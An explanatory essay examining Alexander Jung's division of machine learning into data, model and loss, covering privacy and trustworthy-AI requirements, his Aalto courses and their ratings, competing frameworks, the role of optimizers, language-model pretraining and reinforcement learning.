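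A simpler version removes only the linear relation between the features and the attribute. Suppose a shop wants to predict customers' food preferences without revealing their gender, and two features, x₁ and x₂, have the same covariance with gender. The method keeps only a multiple of the difference x₁ − x₂, which is uncorrelated with gender but may still predict the food preference. This protects against attempts to reconstruct gender with a linear formula. A non-linear method might still succeed, unless the features and the attribute are jointly normally distributed, which is impossible for an attribute with two values.

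Feature selection offers less protection against *membership inference*, in which an attacker uses a trained model to find out whether a person's data were in the training set. In a related attack, someone who roughly knows a person's features can read that person's label from a decision tree's prediction if the person's data point is the only training point in its region. Pfau and Jung recommend changing the model to a shallower tree with a minimum number of training points in every region. One can also change the loss by adding a random linear function to the average loss before minimizing it.

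*Differential privacy* is a formal standard for such randomized methods. A method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one data point and any set S of possible results,

Prob{A(D) ∈ S} ≤ e^ε · Prob{A(D′) ∈ S} + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an observer learns very little about whether that person took part. The 2022 abstract emphasizes features and leaves out this kind of protection.

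### From European requirements to design choices

The European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which are not legally binding, contain seven requirements. Pfau and Jung relate all of them to data, model and loss. For five of the requirements, they discuss each component separately and suggest measures such as these:

| Requirement | Data | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | no psychological traits as labels | simple models | a loss that users understand, such as the 0/1 loss |
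| Robustness and safety | removing outliers or adding perturbed data points | hypotheses that change only gradually with the features | Huber loss or worst-case loss |
| Privacy and data governance | features that reveal little | shallower decision trees | a random term |
| Transparency | data points labelled by the user | simple models, or predictions with explanations | a penalty for disagreement with the user |
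| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | copies of data points with a changed gender | similar predictions for similar people | a penalty for unequal losses between groups |

Robustness translates especially well into design choices because it has a mathematical definition. For a linear model with the absolute error, preparing for the worst change of limited size in the features amounts to adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. But if an attacker can arbitrarily corrupt more than about 9% of the training data, no design choice can bring a classifier's error rate below 10%.

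Before adding a penalty for unfairness, someone has to decide what counts as fair. Data, model and loss can be used to implement that decision, but not to justify it. One definition requires the same prediction for people who are similar apart from a sensitive attribute, such as age on a job platform. Another requires the same average loss for different groups. A constant prediction satisfies the first definition but can violate the second if the groups have different proportions of positive labels. Which attributes count as sensitive also depends on the application, since religion may be irrelevant to a job but relevant to a diet app.

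Some objections concern the choice of label. Police in the Netherlands used a system called ProKid to predict whether children would commit crimes. Pfau and Jung see a conflict with the presumption of innocence and warn that police attention could make the predictions come true. Making the predictions more accurate or explaining them better would not resolve this objection. In the three-component scheme, the remedy would be to choose a different label, which means no longer predicting whether a child will commit crimes.

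Even the requirements in the table depend partly on organizations. Human oversight requires a person with the authority to overrule the program. Transparency includes documenting the source of the data and the training process, and data governance includes secure deletion. European data protection law also requires impact assessments and, in some cases, a data protection officer. Pfau and Jung call technical design choices only "one pillar" of trustworthy AI and want legal experts to help weigh conflicting rights.

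The remaining two requirements are societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Pfau and Jung give each a single section instead of dividing it by component. Technical choices can partly address environmental well-being, since a smaller model generally uses less electricity. Accountability concerns who answers for a decision and how a person harmed by it can obtain redress. Good records help establish what happened, but only an institution can accept responsibility, hear a complaint or pay compensation.

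In *Federated Learning*, Jung applies these ideas to training in which the data stay with their owners. Devices such as smartphones train on their own data and exchange only updates to the model's parameters. The book's third part, chapters 8 to 10, deals with trustworthy AI. Because parameters can reveal something about the data, chapter 9 covers differential privacy and how to measure privacy leakage. Chapter 10 covers attacks, including those that manipulate data or models.

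Chapter 8 has sections on six of the seven European requirements but none on accountability. The omission is significant for federated learning because it is harder to determine who is responsible for a harmful prediction when many owners contribute to training.

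## How has the book been taught and received, and what does its division leave out?

In *Teaching Portfolio*, a document about his courses at Aalto, Jung (2022) writes that the usual way of teaching machine learning did not suit the growing classes there. Many of his students know only basic statistics and calculus. He argues that by identifying data, model and loss, they can explore a wide range of methods without first studying advanced statistics and continuous optimization.

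### The courses

The book came out of or was used in three large courses at Aalto University. It grew out of Machine Learning: Basic Principles, which Jung took over in 2015. Machine Learning, which he created and taught with Stephan Sigg, attracted students from all six of the university's schools. Jung offered a shorter course, Machine Learning with Python, both at Aalto and through FITech, a network of Finnish universities. In 2022, Aalto divided this shorter course into six rounds, each with a part of the book and a coding assignment.

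Students rated the courses on a scale from 1 (fair) to 5 (excellent):

| Course | Edition | Enrolled | Responded | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Principles | 2015 | 224 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Basic Principles | 2016 | 342 | 63% | 3.5 |
| Basic Principles | 2017 | 462 | 51% | 3.3 |
| Basic Principles | 2018 | 774 | 77% | 4.0 |
| Machine Learning | 2021 | 872 | 53% | 3.3 |
| Machine Learning | 2022 | 904 | 47% | 3.6 |
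| Machine Learning with Python | eight editions, 2019–2022 | 107 to 557 | 11% to 34% | 3.8 to 4.2 |

By 2021, the scheme was an official learning outcome of Aalto University's course Machine Learning, which expected students to know how basic methods arise from particular choices of data representation, hypothesis space and loss function. Jung also introduced what he calls a ritual, in which the whole class answers aloud together, to test whether students know the three components.

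By autumn 2023, Pekka Marttinen and Sigg were teaching the course, and Aalto University no longer included the three components in its learning outcomes. The new outcomes included exploring data, using separate data for training, validation and testing, and explaining the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. Aalto added language modelling in 2024. FITech Network University's badge for the course, *Machine learning (Aalto University)* (2025), lists similar topics. Aalto gives no reason for the change, so the change is not evidence against the scheme, but it suggests that the scheme's place in the course depended on Jung. His research group at Aalto still bases its teaching on the three components. The group reports that Machine Learning with Python was the most popular FITech course from 2020 to 2024.

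### What the students thought

Jung considers praise from students the main evidence that his approach works. One student promised never to forget the three components, and another thought that everyone on the course could now name them. Others praised the book and the lectures. These comments show that the components are memorable, but Jung reports no test of whether students can use them to break down an unfamiliar method, and no comparison with students who learned machine learning in another way.

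He also points out that the rating of the Basic Principles course rose from 3.3 in 2015 to 4.0 in 2018, but several things changed at once. Nine people taught the 2017 edition, while Jung taught the 2018 edition alone and had posted the first version of the book that May. The Machine Learning course, which included the scheme in its official learning outcomes, received lower ratings than the 2018 course. The Python course received higher ratings, but at most a third of its students responded.

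In the Machine Learning course, 60% of respondents in 2021 agreed that the teaching methods supported their learning, and 79% did in 2022. The share who expected to benefit from what they had learned barely changed, from 85% to 87%. The course had the same official learning outcomes in both years, so the improvement probably came from something other than the division into data, model and loss.

Jung includes many critical comments in an appendix, with his replies. Students often complained about the lack of practice, and one felt they had learned very little without practical exercises. They answered quizzes about the theory and then had to complete a whole project, which other beginners graded. Jung replaced the quizzes with short coding assignments and added programming demonstrations to the lectures.

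In other comments, some students said that the lectures were incoherent or that they could not see how the methods were connected, which the scheme should make clear. One had trouble understanding loss functions among so many new terms. Another suggested a diagram of data, model and loss that would grow as the course introduced new methods. Jung called this an excellent suggestion and promised to point out each method's design choices more clearly.

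### Reviews and use elsewhere

Irina Ioana Mohorianu reviewed Jung's book in 2024 for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature. In the excerpts on Springer's page for the book, she recommends it as a "thorough entry point" and praises the exercises and references at the end of each chapter. She also says its balance of mathematical details, algorithms and examples suits a wide range of readers. Springer chose these excerpts, and none assesses the division into data, model and loss. There seem to be few independent reviews, and Springer quotes no other.

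According to *Books*, Jung's web page about his textbooks, Springer published a German translation, *Maschinelles Lernen: Die Grundlagen*, in 2024. Aalto University describes the original as widely used in teaching, but gives no figures and names no other university that uses it.

### Other ways to divide machine learning

Many authors divide machine learning into a few components, but they choose different ones. Ten years before the Springer edition of Jung's book, Domingos (2012) also proposed three components in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*: representation, evaluation and optimization. Representation determines the hypothesis space, evaluation corresponds roughly to Jung's loss, and optimization is the method of searching for the best hypothesis. Domingos does not count data as a component and treats the choice of features as related to representation.

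Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville use four components in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016): a dataset, a cost function, an optimization procedure and a model. *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data* (2015) also has four, but combines data and model into one. The other three are the loss, the algorithmic techniques and a function that imposes structure on the model, for example by favouring hypotheses that use only a few features. Jung would count this last function as a penalty within the loss.

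Two recent texts are closer to Jung. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao, defines the risk using a model family, a loss function and a data distribution. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) starts from situations, the correct response to each, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and the rule's average loss.

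Part of the disagreement arises because the sources describe different things. Data, model and loss define a minimization problem, while Domingos and Goodfellow's group describe a program that solves it, and such a program needs a search method. This distinction doesn't settle the matter, because different search methods can find different solutions. Duarte and his co-authors leave optimization out of the definition of risk, but they include the optimization algorithm and the learning rate among the things to change when a model does badly on new data.

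### Does optimization deserve its own place?

Domingos notes that the optimization method helps to determine the result if there is more than one optimum. A small example shows how. Suppose that the only training point has the features (1, 2) and the label 5, and that the model consists of the maps h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has a squared error of zero. Three algorithms that start from (0, 0) find three different pairs:

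- Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features and arrives at (1, 2).
- An algorithm that first adjusts only w₁ reaches zero loss at (5, 0) and stops.
- An algorithm that always changes both weights by the same amount arrives at (5/3, 5/3).

For a new data point with features (2, 1), the three learned hypotheses predict 4, 10 and 5, even though they were learned with the same data, model and loss.

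A neural network's loss usually has many minima. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one after the other, with the pixels in a different order in each version. They compared stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how the weights affect one another. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy on the three versions because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. These networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from identical weights.

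In a second experiment, the networks learned the digits two at a time. Accuracy on the earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The networks are tiny by current standards, so the results show that the optimizer can matter, but not how much it matters in large systems.

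They contrast neural networks with convex problems, where they say the optimizer affects only the speed. That is guaranteed only if the minimum is unique. The squared error in the example with two weights is convex but has many minima, so the choice of algorithm still changes the result.

Jung could reply with the *effective* hypothesis space, which he uses to explain early stopping. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and of these only (1, 2) has zero loss. The second algorithm searches only pairs of the form (c, 0), and the third only pairs (c, c). Each algorithm therefore performs exact ERM in its own smaller model, and data, model and loss again determine the result.

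This reply works, but it changes what "model" means. In the book, an engineer chooses the hypothesis space before the algorithm sees any data, whereas the effective space of gradient descent depends on the training data. If the training point had the features (2, 1), the effective space would consist of multiples of (2, 1) instead. The reply can also become empty, because one could say of any algorithm that its effective model contained only the hypothesis it returned. To be useful, the description has to specify in advance which hypotheses the algorithm can reach, which is easy with two weights but rarely possible with a deep network.

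Pascanu and colleagues also say that the optimizer changes the "effective expressivity" of a model, so they and Jung largely agree on the facts. But they conclude that engineers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for their speed. Their best practical argument is that someone adapting a large pretrained network to a new task often cannot change its architecture but can still change the optimizer. Leaving the optimizer off the list would hide one of the few choices still available. Pascanu and colleagues also cite evidence that adding a penalty to the loss cannot easily reproduce the optimizer's regularizing effect.

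In practice, Jung teaches optimization alongside data, model and loss. Aalto University's 2021 description of Machine Learning has a separate heading for algorithms, which lists gradient descent, greedy search and linear solvers. In *Federated Learning*, Jung introduces data, model and loss first and devotes the next section to computation. He also expanded the part of his deep learning course on choosing optimizers after a student asked for more.

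The scheme can still leave students unsure where optimization belongs. One student on the Machine Learning course mistook ERM and gradient descent for parts of a particular model. Jung replied that both are "generic" and work with different combinations of data, model and loss. He is right that gradient descent works with many combinations, but that doesn't mean it has no effect on the result. For linear regression with plenty of varied data, where his students begin, there is only one minimum, so the choice of algorithm mainly affects speed. Leaving optimization out is therefore a reasonable simplification in a first course, but a poorer one for deep learning.

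### Language-model pretraining

The division fits the pretraining of language models well. In this first stage of training, the model learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text from the tokens before it.

- The data points are positions in the text. The features are the preceding tokens, and the label is the next token.
- The model consists of all the functions that a neural network with a given architecture can compute. A hypothesis returns a probability for every possible next token.
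- The loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the actual next token.

Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" in 60% of cases and "coffee" in 40%. A hypothesis that gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average loss is 0.67, the lowest possible. Duarte, Seljak and Terao state more generally that, with two classes, the hypothesis with the smallest risk returns the true probability of the label given the features.

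Two of the book's assumptions fit text less well. The book assumes that labels take more effort to obtain than features, but here the text already contains all the labels, which is why developers can train on so much data. It also assumes that data points are i.i.d., which is at best an approximation here because neighbouring positions in a document are far from independent.

To write a text, the program chooses a token, adds it to the preceding ones and predicts again. It can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The choice of method greatly affects the text but is not part of the data, the model or the loss. Each chosen token also becomes a feature for the next prediction, so an early mistake can lead the program to sequences unlike any in its training data. This problem does not arise in pretraining, because the text already exists.

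### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the program's actions affect the data it learns from. The features describe the current situation. The hypothesis, called a *policy*, returns an action, and the program may receive a reward for that action.

Constructing a loss from the rewards, as Jung suggests, is harder than it sounds. Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes and starts in a hallway, where it collects 1 gram of dust per minute. It would collect 5 grams per minute in the kitchen, but moving there takes one minute, during which it collects nothing. If the loss is the negative of the immediate reward, staying in the hallway has a loss of −1 and moving has a loss of 0. Minimizing this loss at each step keeps the robot in the hallway, where it collects 10 grams in total, although it would collect 45 if it moved immediately. The loss therefore has to include later rewards,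 which depend on the robot's later actions.

The data are a greater difficulty. If someone has recorded Rumba's true position for a snapshot, an engineer can use this label to compute the loss of every hypothesis in the model, because the position does not depend on the prediction. A reward, however, provides information only about the action the robot took, so a robot that never leaves the hallway collects no data about the kitchen. The distribution of data points also changes with the policy, whereas the book's definition of risk assumes one fixed distribution p(x, y).

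The definition works if one treats a whole ten-minute run as a single data point, which includes the starting position and everything random that could affect the run, such as where the dust lies. The loss is then the negative of the total dust the policy would collect. The distribution of these data points no longer depends on the policy, and Jung's notation L((x, y), h) allows such a loss because it takes the entire hypothesis h as an input. An engineer can compare policies by ordinary ERM in a simulator that can repeat a run under identical conditions. Nobody can repeat the same ten minutes on a real robot, so testing a new policy there requires a new run.

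The program must therefore also explore, which means trying some actions in order to learn, even if they bring less reward at first. *Exploration* could be counted as a choice of data, though in the book's standard methods the engineer assembles the data set before learning starts, while here the program adds to it as it learns. Jung's suggestion concerns only the loss and does not cover this decision.

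Duarte, Seljak and Terao put reinforcement learning in a separate section from supervised learning, together with optimal control and active learning, in which a program chooses which data points to have labeled. Jung's division fits better when a program learns only from a fixed record of past actions, because its policy cannot change the data. But if nobody ever sent the robot to the kitchen, the record contains no data on how much dust is there.
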